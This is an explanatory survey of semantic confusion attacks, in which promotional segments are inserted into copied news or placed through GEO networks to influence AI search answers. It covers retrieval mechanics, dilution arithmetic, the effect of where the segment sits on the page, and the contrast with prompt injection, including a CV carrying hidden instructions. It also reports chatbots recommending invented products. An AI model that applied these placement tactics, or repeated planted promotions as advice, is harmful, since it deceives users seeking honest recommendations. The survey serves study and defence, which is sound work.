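# Semantic confusion attacks: promotional text inserted into genuine news to influence AI search answers

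## What a semantic confusion attack is and which system it targets

Semantic confusion is a form of search-engine spam. A spammer inserts a short promotional passage into legitimate text, often a news story, and publishes the result as one page, which looks ordinary to a filter or a hurried reader. The technique is older than AI search, but since 2025 researchers have also tested it against AI search engines, which retrieve web pages for a question and have a language model write an answer from them. If the passage gets into the answer, it looks like advice rather than an advertisement.

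In an invented example, a regional newspaper reports that a city council has voted to close an old bridge to cars but keep it open to cyclists. Someone copies the report word for word onto another website and adds three sentences halfway down about the Halvern 3, a bicycle light that doesn't exist. They claim that it outlasts every other light on sale and is the favourite of commuters who use the bridge. Some weeks later, a user in another town asks an AI search engine which bicycle light to buy for winter commuting. If the engine's search returns the page, the language model may receive the added sentences along with the news report, and it may include the Halvern 3 in its suggestions, with a link to what looks like local news. The newspaper's text is the host article, and the three added sentences are the promotional segment, which is plain advertising copy visible to anyone who opens the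 page.

### Origin of the term

In a semantic confusion attack, a spammer copies a large piece of normal content from a legitimate site and inserts a small piece of promotional text, so that a search engine treats the page as normal and indexes the promotion with the rest. *Mingling of Clear and Muddy Water* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2021) named the technique in a study of black-hat search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of raising a page's search ranking by methods that break the search engine's rules. The spammers in the study promoted online gambling and pornography, which the law in some countries keeps them from advertising openly. Their usual method was keyword stuffing, the repetition of search terms on a page, but search engines can easily detect and penalise repeated text. Automated "spinning" avoids this by rewording a text so that copies no longer look like duplicates,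 while semantic confusion disguises the subject of the page.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the term to AI search in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, where they used it in two ways. In one experiment, semantic confusion was one of five established spam techniques. They collected real examples of each from Google results and tested them on nine AI search engines, and the semantic confusion pages got past the engines more often than the others. In a second experiment, they built their own version by inserting a promotional segment into "unmodified news content" on 50 test websites that advertised made-up brands of an ordinary product.

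So the name covers two rather different kinds of page. On a gambling page, the copied news text serves mainly as a disguise, because a filter would block the promotion if it stood alone. A paragraph about a bicycle light doesn't need that disguise, but the news story can still make it more credible and perhaps more likely to turn up in a search. Evidence about one kind of page therefore applies only partly to the other, and it seems wise to check which kind a given result concerns.

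Luo and Chen (2026) tested a similar attack, "passage injection", as one of three attack styles against product recommendations in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. They took pages that a real search had returned for a shopping question and added a paragraph promoting a fake brand, leaving the rest untouched. Those pages were already on topic and usually named real competitors, whereas the bridge story has little to do with lights. They also gave the page directly to the model, so the test could measure the page's effect on the answer but not its chances of being found.

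Both studies assume an attacker with limited access. Chen and colleagues' attacker fully controls several websites but cannot see any of the engine's intermediate output. Luo and Chen's attacker does not know which model will process the page and has no access to its training data, the search index or the user's question. Both attackers can only publish text, and whether it has any effect depends on what the engine does between receiving a question and answering it.

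### From question to answer

AI search is based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Chen and colleagues examined how ten products do this, five commercial and five open-source, and ran the open-source ones locally to inspect their logs. They describe the process in three phases.

The engine begins by interpreting the question. Some questions never lead to a search, because the model answers from memory or refuses, so no web page can affect the response. When the engine does search, it usually rewrites the question first; eight of the ten products clearly did so. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT might rewrite this as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Google's version, which it calls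 query fan-out, might turn a question about a lawn full of weeds into separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

AI search engines rewrite users' questions more thoroughly than these examples suggest. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic between ChatGPT's web version and its servers. In the 2,939 runs with visible queries, which used GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) sent 651 consumer questions to a smaller OpenAI model and found that it split each into about four queries, kept 43% of the question's words and added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of the queries. Two runs of the same question on the same day produced queries that overlapped by only 2.7%. Whoever wrote the Halvern 3 paragraph would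 therefore find it much harder to guess the engine's queries than the questions people ask.

In the retrieval phase, the engine's retriever sends the rewritten queries to an outside search service or to the engine's own index and collects candidate pages. A reranker then scores and reorders them. A page's position in ordinary web search is a poor guide to whether the engine will retrieve it. Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries through Google and found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50.

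Finally, the language model writes the answer and attaches links to some of its sources. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) notes that the model may see only the snippets that a search returns, not whole pages. If the snippet from a blended page comes from the paragraphs about the bridge, the model never receives the promotion.

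The phases can repeat. In the traces that Jiang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.4 Thinking issued nearly twelve queries per question over about three rounds, and its later queries were narrower. Chen and Koudas saw their model search again for vendors it had found in the first round. For an invented product, a second search like this would presumably find nothing, or only other pages by the same promoter.

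### How a search system matches pages to queries

Word-matching search scores a page by the query words it contains. The standard formula is BM25. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a paper from a company that sells measurements of brand visibility in AI answers, uses a rescaled form of it. In its basic form the score of a page *d* for a query *q* is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{tf(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{tf(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

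Here *tf* is the number of times the word *w* occurs on the page, |*d*| is the page's length, and IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word levels off, and *b* controls how strongly the formula penalises long pages. With Tannenbaum's values of 1.5 and 0.75, one occurrence of a word on a page of average length contributes 1 times its IDF weight. Ten occurrences contribute about 2.17 times the weight, and further repetition cannot raise this above 2.5. One occurrence on a page twice the average length contributes 0.69 times the weight.

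Embeddings let a search system match a query to a page that shares no words with it. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The search system compares the query's vector with the vector of each page or passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. A query for "lamp for riding to work in the dark" can then find a page about a "commuter bike light".

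A page that covers two subjects is hard to represent with this method because one vector has to stand for both. Many systems therefore split pages into passages and give each its own vector. Google tells website owners that they don't need to split up their pages because its systems can "understand the nuance of multiple topics on a page" and show users the relevant part. A page that blends promotional text into genuine news could benefit from this ability too.

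Word matching and vector comparison are fast enough to cover a very large index, but they are crude. A reranker is typically a slower model that takes the question and one candidate text together and scores how well the text answers the question. Because of the computation required, the engine applies it only to the candidates that the faster methods found.

Commercial engines do not publish how they combine these parts. Chen and Koudas tried to infer it for ChatGPT by measuring how the order of its retrieved pages correlated with each kind of score. The correlation was 0.20 for similarity in meaning and 0.08 for BM25. Both figures are low, so most of the ordering comes from signals that outsiders cannot observe.

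### Four outcomes that studies call success

A claim that an attack on AI search "worked" can mean that the engine retrieved the page, that the answer linked to the page as a source, that the answer named the product, or that the answer recommended it. An attack often achieves some of these results without the others, so figures from different studies are hard to compare without knowing which result each study counted.

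Most retrieved pages are never cited. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 pages it cited were among those its search had returned. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of the search results and 3.5% of those in places eleven to twenty. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidates and 6.5 citations per run for GPT-5.5 Instant. They studied a different model in the consumer product and also counted supporting pages attached to a cited source, which probably explains some of the gap.

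An answer can also cite a page without mentioning the product it promotes. For example, an answer about cycling policy could link to the copied bridge story and say nothing about lights. Answers can also mention brands that none of their cited pages name. In Chen and Koudas's data, this was true of 46% of the brand mentions that the question had not prompted. *From Prompt to Recommendation* includes a separate term in its model for such mentions, and *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) also treats a brand's exposure in the answer as a separate outcome that comes after citation.

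When a model mentions a well-known brand without citing a source, the mention may plausibly come from its training data, but a mention of a newly invented brand is very unlikely to. Luo and Chen tested this by asking the models their shopping questions without any web pages, and their fake brand names appeared in 5 of 1,680 answers. When an invented product appears in an answer, the planted text is almost certainly the reason.

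An answer can name a product without recommending it, for example by mentioning the Halvern 3 only to warn that no independent review of it exists. Luo and Chen's main measure, the fooled rate, is the share of test cases in which the answer names the fake brand, whatever it says about it. In their main experiment, 1,154 cases met this test. The brand appeared in the answer's numbered list of recommendations in 99.0% of these cases, and a scan for warning words flagged 0.9%. Naming the brand therefore almost always meant recommending it. But the prompts asked for a ranked list, and an engine answering in free prose might behave differently.

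Other studies use different definitions. Nestaas and colleagues record a recommendation when the answer recommends the product in words, and a citation only when it also links to the product's page. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker wants visitors, so they count an attack as successful if the answer contains a clickable reference to the attacker's site. Luo and Chen would count an answer that praised the Halvern 3 without a link as a success, while Chen and colleagues would count it as a failure.

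### Differences from prompt injection and from planted facts

Prompt injection is the better-known way to manipulate a language model through a web page. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, hoping the model will follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements. An applicant could try to exploit it by writing an instruction to the model into the CV. The weakness is hard to remove because, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported, language models do not distinguish between data and instructions.

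A promotional segment contains no instructions to the model. Nestaas and colleagues illustrate the difference between advertising and instructions with two web pages for fictional cameras. One carries ordinary advertising copy. The other has a short product description and an order to the model in tiny white letters that a human visitor cannot see. The Halvern 3 paragraph is like the advertising copy, but inserted into somebody else's article. A model that repeats it is still doing what the user asked, which was to find a product, and a filter that looks for commands will not detect it.

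The boundary with prompt injection is not perfectly sharp. In some of their tests on search engines, Nestaas and colleagues found that greeting the engine by name and praising a product was enough to manipulate it, without any command. They concluded that defences against prompt injection may not stop this wider kind of manipulation. Chen and colleagues left prompt injection out of their experiments because others had studied it well and its effect depends heavily on the exact prompt.

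Semantic confusion also differs from attacks that plant a false answer to a factual question. Luo and Chen call these attacks retrieval poisoning and describe an attacker who wants to spread misinformation and can write directly into a private document collection. Someone promoting a product on the open web has no such access and must get the page found by ordinary means. Anyone can check the year a model gives for a treaty, but "Which bicycle light should I buy?" has many acceptable answers, so adding the Halvern 3 in second place doesn't make the list look obviously wrong.

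## Where blended pages come from

Someone who can only publish text has three main ways to get an advertisement next to genuine writing. They can copy the writing onto a site they control, plant the advertisement on a site that search engines already trust, or pay someone to publish it among real news. Only copying routinely puts the promotional segment and the host article on the same page. Planting and paying mostly produce whole promotional pages, which benefit from the reputation of the surrounding site or account. Researchers have counted large numbers of all three, but nobody seems to have counted pages like the bridge story, where a paragraph about an ordinary product sits inside a copied news report.

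### Copied text

The main count of copied and blended pages comes from Yang and colleagues. In April 2020 they tried to visit 4.5 million randomly chosen domains and obtained pages from 3.2 million of them. Their detector classed 78,743 of these pages (about 2.4%) as spam that mixed legitimate text with gambling or pornography. They then followed links from a sample of the spam pages to another 3,318 domains, bringing the total to 82,061. Gambling accounted for 95% of the total.

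The rate depends heavily on which domains are checked. On a university network with more than 30,000 users, the same detector found blended pages on only 0.2% of the 11.5 million domains that the network's computers looked up between April 2020 and January 2021. Both figures leave out most kinds of advertising because the detector was trained to recognise only gambling and pornography, mainly on Chinese-language pages. It would probably have classified a news story with an inserted promotion for a bicycle light as normal.

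On 86% of the spam domains (70,727 of 82,061), the page linked to a gambling or pornography site or to other spam pages. Yang and colleagues put this share above 95% in their discussion, but that doesn't match their own counts. Another 9% used cloaking, showing copied text to search engines' crawlers but sending human visitors to the promoted site. The remaining 5% hid the copied text beneath a full-screen frame that displayed the promoted site.

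So on about one spam domain in seven, the copied text was meant only for crawlers. An AI search engine that reads only a page's text would probably miss the frame or redirect too, so the page could affect an answer only through promotional words in that text. In the framed page that Yang and colleagues reproduce, those words were in the title, above an ordinary-looking menu with entries such as "Education".

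The most common host text was about education, not news. Yang and colleagues suggest that spammers prefer it because it is reputable and readers trust it. Some spammers reused an institution's own page, with 771 spam pages imitating the official page of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 164 imitating that of Tencent, a large internet company. The education category could well include some news, such as stories about university entrance exams, because the detector sorted host text by subjects it had learned from Sina News articles.

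Much of this spam was organised. Yang and colleagues grouped pages that linked to the same gambling or pornography site and identified 157 campaigns covering 21,374 domains. The largest campaign used 1,758 domains, all with full-screen frames. The second largest used 1,440 domains and 22 different visitor-counter accounts, which suggests that the promoted site's owner had hired several spammers.

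Google had indexed many of the pages. When the researchers searched Google for 1,000 of the spam domains, 5,191 of the 5,373 results they could open were spam pages of the same kind. But they searched for each domain by name, so this doesn't show that anyone asking an ordinary question would have found these pages.

### Advertising planted on trusted sites

A new page on an unknown domain has little reputation, so some promoters use a site that already has a reputation. In *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* (2016), Liao, Yuan and colleagues called this "promotional infection", in which an attacker exploits a weakness in a legitimate website to put advertising on it. They concentrated on web addresses reserved for particular kinds of institution, such as .edu and .gov, and searched them for terms that seemed out of place, such as "casino" or "cheap essay". They found advertising on 11,473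 of about 100,000 sites, covering roughly a million pages. More than a thousand pages under the California government's domain pointed to one online casino, and a campaign selling essays used the sites of 102 American universities.

About 11% of the 100,000 sites were infected, but this rate does not describe institutional sites in general, because the sites had come up in searches for suspicious terms. The infected sites made up about 3% of all the .edu domains that Liao and colleagues estimated to exist, and about 3% of the .gov domains. They checked only about a quarter of those domains, so the true share may have been higher.

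Attackers had good reasons to choose these sites. Liao and colleagues compared institutional sites with ordinary ones, mostly .com, that the same three campaigns had infected. Between 50% and 75% of the institutional sites were among the million most popular websites, against 10% to 30% of the ordinary ones, and a link from a popular site does more to raise the promoted site in search results. Owners of institutional sites were also slower to clean up, removing 12% of the infections within ten days, while owners of ordinary sites removed over 25%. Liao and colleagues blame this partly on university departments running their own servers, often with old software.

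In a random sample of 100 infected pages, about 20 contained spam that someone had posted without breaking into the site, for example in a comment or a forum. A spam comment under a genuine article is probably the closest these cases come to semantic confusion. The break-ins often produced complete promotional pages at a university's address, with no genuine article around the advertisement. Liao and colleagues recovered a toolkit that attackers had used on 1,037 of the sites to generate these pages and upload them to the server.

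A promoter can get a similar page without breaking in or posting a comment. On some websites, a search that finds nothing still creates a page with the search words in its address and title. A spammer can search for an advertising slogan, then post links to the resulting page elsewhere so that search engines will index it. *Into the Dark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study conducted with Baidu, China's largest search engine, found 3,222,864 such addresses on 10,209 websites in data from May to September 2023. Of those websites, 361 were news and media sites. About 77% of the activity promoted adult content and 20% gambling.

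Spammers again wanted the host's reputation, and this time it cost them almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested 50,762 prominent domains and found that spammers could have used 18% of them in this way, including the BBC's. Baidu's logs recorded about 6 million views of the promotional pages in four days. One person can account for many views, so this figure doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that the pages reached millions of users.

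These pages are less like semantic confusion than the infected ones, because they contain no genuine article, only the site's own menus and a message that the search found nothing. Both studies also measured ordinary search engines. Neither tested how a language model would respond to such a page, which would provide a reputable address and a slogan but nothing to support the slogan.

### Paid articles among reposted news

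Sellers of ordinary products can buy publication. Agencies now offer this as part of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI search engines cite or recommend it. The trade attracted wide attention in China on 15 March 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV exposed it in its annual consumer-rights programme. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider showed CCTV's reporters the method by inventing a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". AI chatbots then recommended it. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported four days after the broadcast that one chatbot had been suggesting the Apollo-9 to users who asked for wristbands.

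The televised demonstration succeeded with one invented product, which does not show how often the method fails. It also used ranked lists and other promotional content rather than segments inside genuine news stories, so it is evidence about GEO in general and only indirectly about semantic confusion.

Regulators and experts warned of "data poisoning" in the days that followed (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*), but the trade went on. In June, *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026), an investigation of the business behind AI recommendations, found that the exposure had made more people aware of the trade. Some agencies had stopped advertising that they could influence a model's answers and now offered "source management". To test whether a campaign had worked, they asked the AI about a type of product beforehand, when the client's brand was missing from the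 answer, and again afterwards to see whether it had appeared.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of this trade in *GEOHUNTER*, which traces one operation from the accounts that publish its articles to the AI answers that cite them. They first ordered two articles about a made-up company from a GEO agency. The articles appeared on Bilibili and 360kuai, Chinese platforms that host articles from outside contributors. They then identified the brands promoted in other articles from the two accounts that had posted them, and searched for those brands to find more accounts. They later extended the search to Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform.

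They counted an account as part of the network if it had published in 2025 or later and showed at least one sign of coordination: it promoted several clients, it shared a title with another account promoting the same client, or it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. This gave 3,755 accounts. After leaving out genuine news outlets, they collected articles from 1,985 of these accounts and classed 466,357 articles as paid placements.

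Tang and colleagues bought two of these placements themselves and inferred the rest. Only 11% name an identified client in the title. The researchers recognised the others from the wording of the title, with an automatic classifier or from the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels for 89% of a sample of 153 articles, which is reasonably good. The test of the accounts is less reassuring, because the sample contained only seven accounts that the checker considered ordinary, and the rule had wrongly accepted five of them. The search also missed many accounts, including perhaps a third of those it could have found on Bilibili. The network is clearly large, but it could be larger or smaller than estimated.

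The network's promotions are quite unlike the gambling spam of 2020. Tang and colleagues classed 96% of the placements for lesser-known brands as advertising for ordinary goods and services, such as cosmetics, liver pills and exam courses. The network also blends promotion with news across an account's feed rather than within a page. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts' roughly 733,000 articles were placements, and most of the others were reposted news or company announcements. Each placement is entirely promotional, but the account as a whole looks something like a trade news site.

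Few people visit these pages. The median network account on Bilibili had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets that appeared in the same searches. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients and had three followers. Tang and colleagues say that the accounts generally present themselves as news outlets or experts, though only 11.5% of those on Baijiahao had news-style names.

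The reposted news doesn't seem to have helped the accounts reach AI answers. Among the Baijiahao accounts that promoted the brands in the researchers' test, those that AI assistants cited had published a smaller share of reposted news and announcements than the uncited ones. The cited accounts had published more "listicles", ranked lists with titles such as "Which brand of liver-support tablets is best?". A listicle answers a shopper's question directly, which a news story with an advertisement inside it usually doesn't. But AI assistants had cited only 13 Baijiahao accounts, so this evidence is weak.

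To measure the network's reach, Tang and colleagues put nine requests for recommendations to nine AI assistants in October 2026, in most cases three times each. They could retrieve 1,580 of the pages that the assistants cited, and they calculated the network's share in three ways:

| What counts as coming from the network | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| Pages by an account in the network | 4.5% |
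| Also likely copies on other websites | 7.2% |
| Also any page that names the client in question | 20% |

The 20% figure includes genuine coverage of the brands, so it is an upper limit. Even 4.5% is high for a single operation, but the questions came from product categories that the network was already targeting, so the share across all AI answers must be far smaller. The share also varied widely between assistants. Accounts in the network wrote 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin, which draws heavily on Baijiahao, and none of those cited by ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues reached ChatGPT through an API that ran 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so the ChatGPT result may not hold for the current product.

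They also checked how often the answers named the brands. They chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's type of product, three times. The assistants named the client in 52% of the 334 answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. With only 14 questions, the difference is not statistically significant.

The 52% looks high for little-known brands, but Tang and colleagues could not tell how much of it was due to the placements. They could not see what the assistants would have answered without them, and some of the clients also had independent coverage. If the articles caused the mentions, one might expect brands with more articles to appear more often, but they did not, either in this test or in a separate one with 40 other clients. The results differed mainly by category. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of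 answers about exam preparation and home storage devices, for example, but in at most 17% of those about cat food and air conditioners.

In the test with nine questions, the client appeared in 59% of answers when at least one cited page mentioned it, and in 15% otherwise. The cited pages may have influenced the answers, but the difference could also arise because well-known brands appear more often in both pages and answers. Tang and colleagues therefore describe all these figures as associations.

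One bicycle brand's placements can be linked more closely to AI answers. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 placements naming the brand, many of which described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews, given the same question, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. A distinctive phrase like this is much easier to trace than a brand name, although the researchers still could not tell which page had supplied it.

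The articles changed after the March broadcast, though the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall. On Bilibili, titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle brand's campaign switched abruptly in September, partly to articles that used a news item as a hook. These may be the closest thing in the network to semantic confusion, but Tang and colleagues classified them by title and did not measure how much genuine news they contained.

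### Sponsored articles on real news sites

Promoters can also buy space on a genuine news site, usually for an advertorial, a whole promotional article in the format of the site's own reporting. Advertorials may or may not be clearly labeled. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often AI search engines cite advertorials on news sites, or news stories that contain a paid paragraph.

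The nearest figure comes from Muck Rack, which sells public-relations software. Its *Earned Media Consistently Drives AI Citations, Holding at 84%* (2026) analysed more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and classed 0.3% of the citations as paid or advertorial, compared with 27% as journalism. The 0.3% is weak evidence that sponsored articles hardly matter, because the category doesn't fit the question well. It isn't limited to news sites, since Muck Rack's 2025 definitions, in a presentation on PRWeek's website, include "pages with marketing intent" as well as sponsored content. An unlabelled advertorial could also easily pass as journalism. And because the figure is a share of citations, it could be low either because AI search engines avoid sponsored articles or because such articles are rare.

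Press releases are a related case, since companies write them and news sites often republish them. Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* (2025) found that their share of AI citations rose from 0.2% in July 2025 to 1% in December. By May 2026 it was 1.1%, according to PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what's fueling AI search today*. BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations* found that local news sites received only 0.18% of all citations of news. An advertisement inserted into a copy of a regional newspaper story may therefore rarely reach AI answers, although BuzzStream's questions had no local angle and a question about the bridge might have produced a different result.

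Tang and colleagues also found 51 accounts belonging to real news outlets that carried sponsored content, and set these accounts aside. Nine of the 1,580 pages that the AI assistants cited came from such outlets, but their method cannot show whether anyone paid for those pages.

Search engines and governments have rules that cover this material. China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online articles that promote goods without a label. In September 2026, China's internet regulator named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

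Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and its policies apply to news as well as other pages. In May 2026 it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" to the definition, which had previously mentioned only ranking, according to Search Engine Land. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change only applied existing rules to AI answers. A promotional segment hidden in a copied news story easily fits the definition. A clearly labelled advertorial that a newspaper publishes for its own readers is harder to call spam because it need not deceive anyone, even if an AI search engine later repeats its claims without the label.

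## How an inserted segment changes what gets retrieved

An AI search engine usually retrieves a blended page because of the host article. The promotional segment is short and on a different subject, so the engine tends to retrieve the page for questions about the news and miss it for questions about the product. The engine can also retrieve the page for product questions if the host article's subject is close to the product, or if the engine splits pages into small pieces before indexing them.

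### Planted text without a host

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether planted text is retrieved when it has no relevant material around it. They used 11 standard search collections, each with between about 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and picked 100 ordinary questions for each collection. For every question, they added one planted text and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. Without optimisation, it never did.

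The planted text was an instruction to answer "Yes", which was unrelated to the questions. An advertisement for a bicycle light would presumably rank higher for a question about bicycle lights. But to reach the top five, it would still have to be more similar to the question than the fifth-best genuine document. Chang and colleagues measured this threshold and found that it largely explained when their optimised texts succeeded. On MS MARCO, a collection of short passages from Bing searches, the threshold averaged 0.75 when an optimised text got into the top five and was as high as 0.82 when one failed. Shopping questions probably have high thresholds too, since so many pages compete to answer them.

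Genuine text on the right subject is retrieved much more often. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) altered genuine documents to include a false claim while keeping their style and most of their content. Even the simplest version, without the paper's refinements, reached the top five results for 47% of questions about biomedical literature. The two papers used different collections and embedding models, so the gap between zero and 47% doesn't cleanly measure what genuine text contributes. However, an altered article about a drug trial is still about that trial, so a search for the trial can find it. The host article in a semantic confusion attack should have the same advantage, but only for questions about its own subject.

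### One vector for two subjects

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose the bridge story has 720 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) and the Halvern 3 advertisement adds 80, so that the advertisement makes up 10% of the page. Let **n** be a vector for the news topic and **p** a vector for the product. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular, meaning that the two subjects have nothing in common. If the page's vector is a weighted average of the two, with a share *s* for the promotion, its cosine similarity to each subject is

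$$\cos(\text{page},\mathbf{n})=\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}},\qquad \cos(\text{page},\mathbf{p})=\frac{s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}}$$

| Promotion's share of the page | Similarity to the news topic | Similarity to the product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 30% | 0.919 | 0.394 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |

An advertisement that fills 10% of the page barely affects how well the page matches a question about the bridge, and the page hardly matches a question about bicycle lights. If a product question required a similarity of 0.75, the advertisement would have to fill about 53% of the page, and the news story would no longer disguise it very well.

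Choosing a better host article changes the result far more than lengthening the advertisement. Suppose the host is a genuine review of bicycle lights, with a similarity of 0.8 to the product question. Adding the same 10% of promotion raises the similarity to about 0.84. The page is now a strong candidate for retrieval, but the review would have been nearly as strong without the advertisement. The pages that Luo and Chen altered in their passage injection tests were also strong candidates beforehand, because a search for the shopping question had already returned them.

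There is good evidence for the dilution that the example describes, although real embedding models don't simply average the subjects of a text, and unrelated texts rarely have a similarity of exactly zero. In *SkillRep*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied searches over "skills", documents that tell AI agents how to do a type of task. They identified the section of each document that best matched a request and deleted the words that connected the two. The section's similarity to the request fell by 0.050, but the whole document's fell by only 0.007. So a few relevant words in one part of a document may make very little difference to its overall vector.

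They also added unrelated sections to the documents that the requests needed, to test how this affected retrieval of the original content. They scored each request as 100 divided by the rank of the first correct document, or zero if it ranked below tenth, and averaged the results. When each document was represented by a single vector, two unrelated sections reduced the average from 63.4 to 56.4, and eight reduced it to 53.8. Extra copies of a document's own least relevant section lowered it by at most 1.4 points, so the damage came mainly from the new subject matter rather than the added length. A three-sentence advertisement is much shorter than two sections, so it would probably harm the bridge story's retrieval less.

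However, the illustration may understate the chance of finding the advertisement. *Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests in which the answer was a short passage within a long text about something else. The best of the four embedding models tested ranked the right document first at least 89% of the time when documents had up to 4,000 tokens. For longer documents, this fell to 30% in one test and 23% in the other. Most news stories are well under 4,000 tokens, so these results suggest that a single vector could preserve some trace of an inserted paragraph.

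But the competing documents in those tests were also mostly filler, so a faint trace of the right passage was enough to get a document retrieved. The bridge story would compete with whole pages about bicycle lights, so a faint trace seems unlikely to be enough.

### Word matching and the length of the page

Word matching responds differently to an inserted segment. In the BM25 formula, text other than the query words affects a page's score only through the page's length, so a short advertisement added to a story about a bridge barely lowers the story's score in a search for news about the bridge. With the common settings *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, a query word that appears three times in a story of average length contributes 1.571 times its rarity weight. If the advertisement makes the page 10% longer, the contribution falls to 1.538, a loss of about 2%. Doubling the page's length reduces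 it to 1.294, a loss of about 18%.

The same formula gives the advertisement a surprisingly high score. If the inserted sentences use the word "light" three times and the whole page is of average length, the word again contributes 1.571 times its weight. On a page of the same length that is entirely about bicycle lights and uses the word ten times, it contributes 1.964 times its weight. The blended page therefore gets 80% of the dedicated page's score for that word, even though nine-tenths of its text is about a bridge. The dedicated page would probably match more of the other words in a full query.

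Sun and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of search. They sorted requests by how much of the relevant material a single vector had lost. The one-vector retriever scored 77.3 on the fifth of requests with the least loss and 56.1 on the fifth with the most, where BM25 had its best results. An engine that combines both methods could therefore retrieve the bridge story for a question about bicycle lights even if its vector search missed it. A reranker would still have to rate the story above pages that are actually about lights.

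### Where the segment sits on the page

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) reported the earliest detailed test of promotional sentences inside otherwise relevant text, in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*. For each of 43 questions, they took the 100 MS MARCO passages that BM25 ranked highest. They inserted text into one passage at a time, ranked the 100 again and recorded how many places the altered passage lost.

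Researchers compared BM25 with three neural ranking models. Contriever gives the question and the passage one vector each. ColBERT keeps a separate vector for every token and matches the question's tokens against the passage's. The third, monoT5, processes the question and passage together, as many rerankers do.

In the first experiment, the inserted text was irrelevant because it came from passages that answered other questions. The table gives the average number of places lost.

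| Ranking method | Inserted before the passage | In the middle | After the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Contriever | 13.6 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| monoT5 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| ColBERT | 5.8 | 1.5 | none |

BM25 ignores word order, so the position of the inserted text did not affect its scores. All three neural models penalised irrelevant text much less when it came at the end of the passage. ColBERT scored the original passage above the altered one in only about 55% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

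These figures measure how well a page keeps its ranking for questions it already answered. They provide no evidence that an advertisement improves a page's ranking, which Parry and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Parry and colleagues also didn't search for the promoted products, so the experiments don't show whether searching with a question about a product would retrieve the altered passage.

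They explain the effect of position by "attention bleed-through". Attention is the mechanism by which such models adjust the representation of each token according to the other tokens in the text. On this account, a relevant sentence makes irrelevant text that follows it seem more relevant. They tested this by placing irrelevant text immediately before or after the sentence most similar to the question. Placing it after that sentence instead of before reduced monoT5's penalty from 6.9 places to 3.0, and ColBERT's from 3.7 to nothing.

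This supports the account, but a simpler explanation is that the models may just give less weight to later text, since text placed after an important sentence is on average further down the passage. For monoT5 and Contriever, inserted text was slightly better hidden at the very end of the passage than right after the important sentence, which is easier to explain by a general preference for beginnings.

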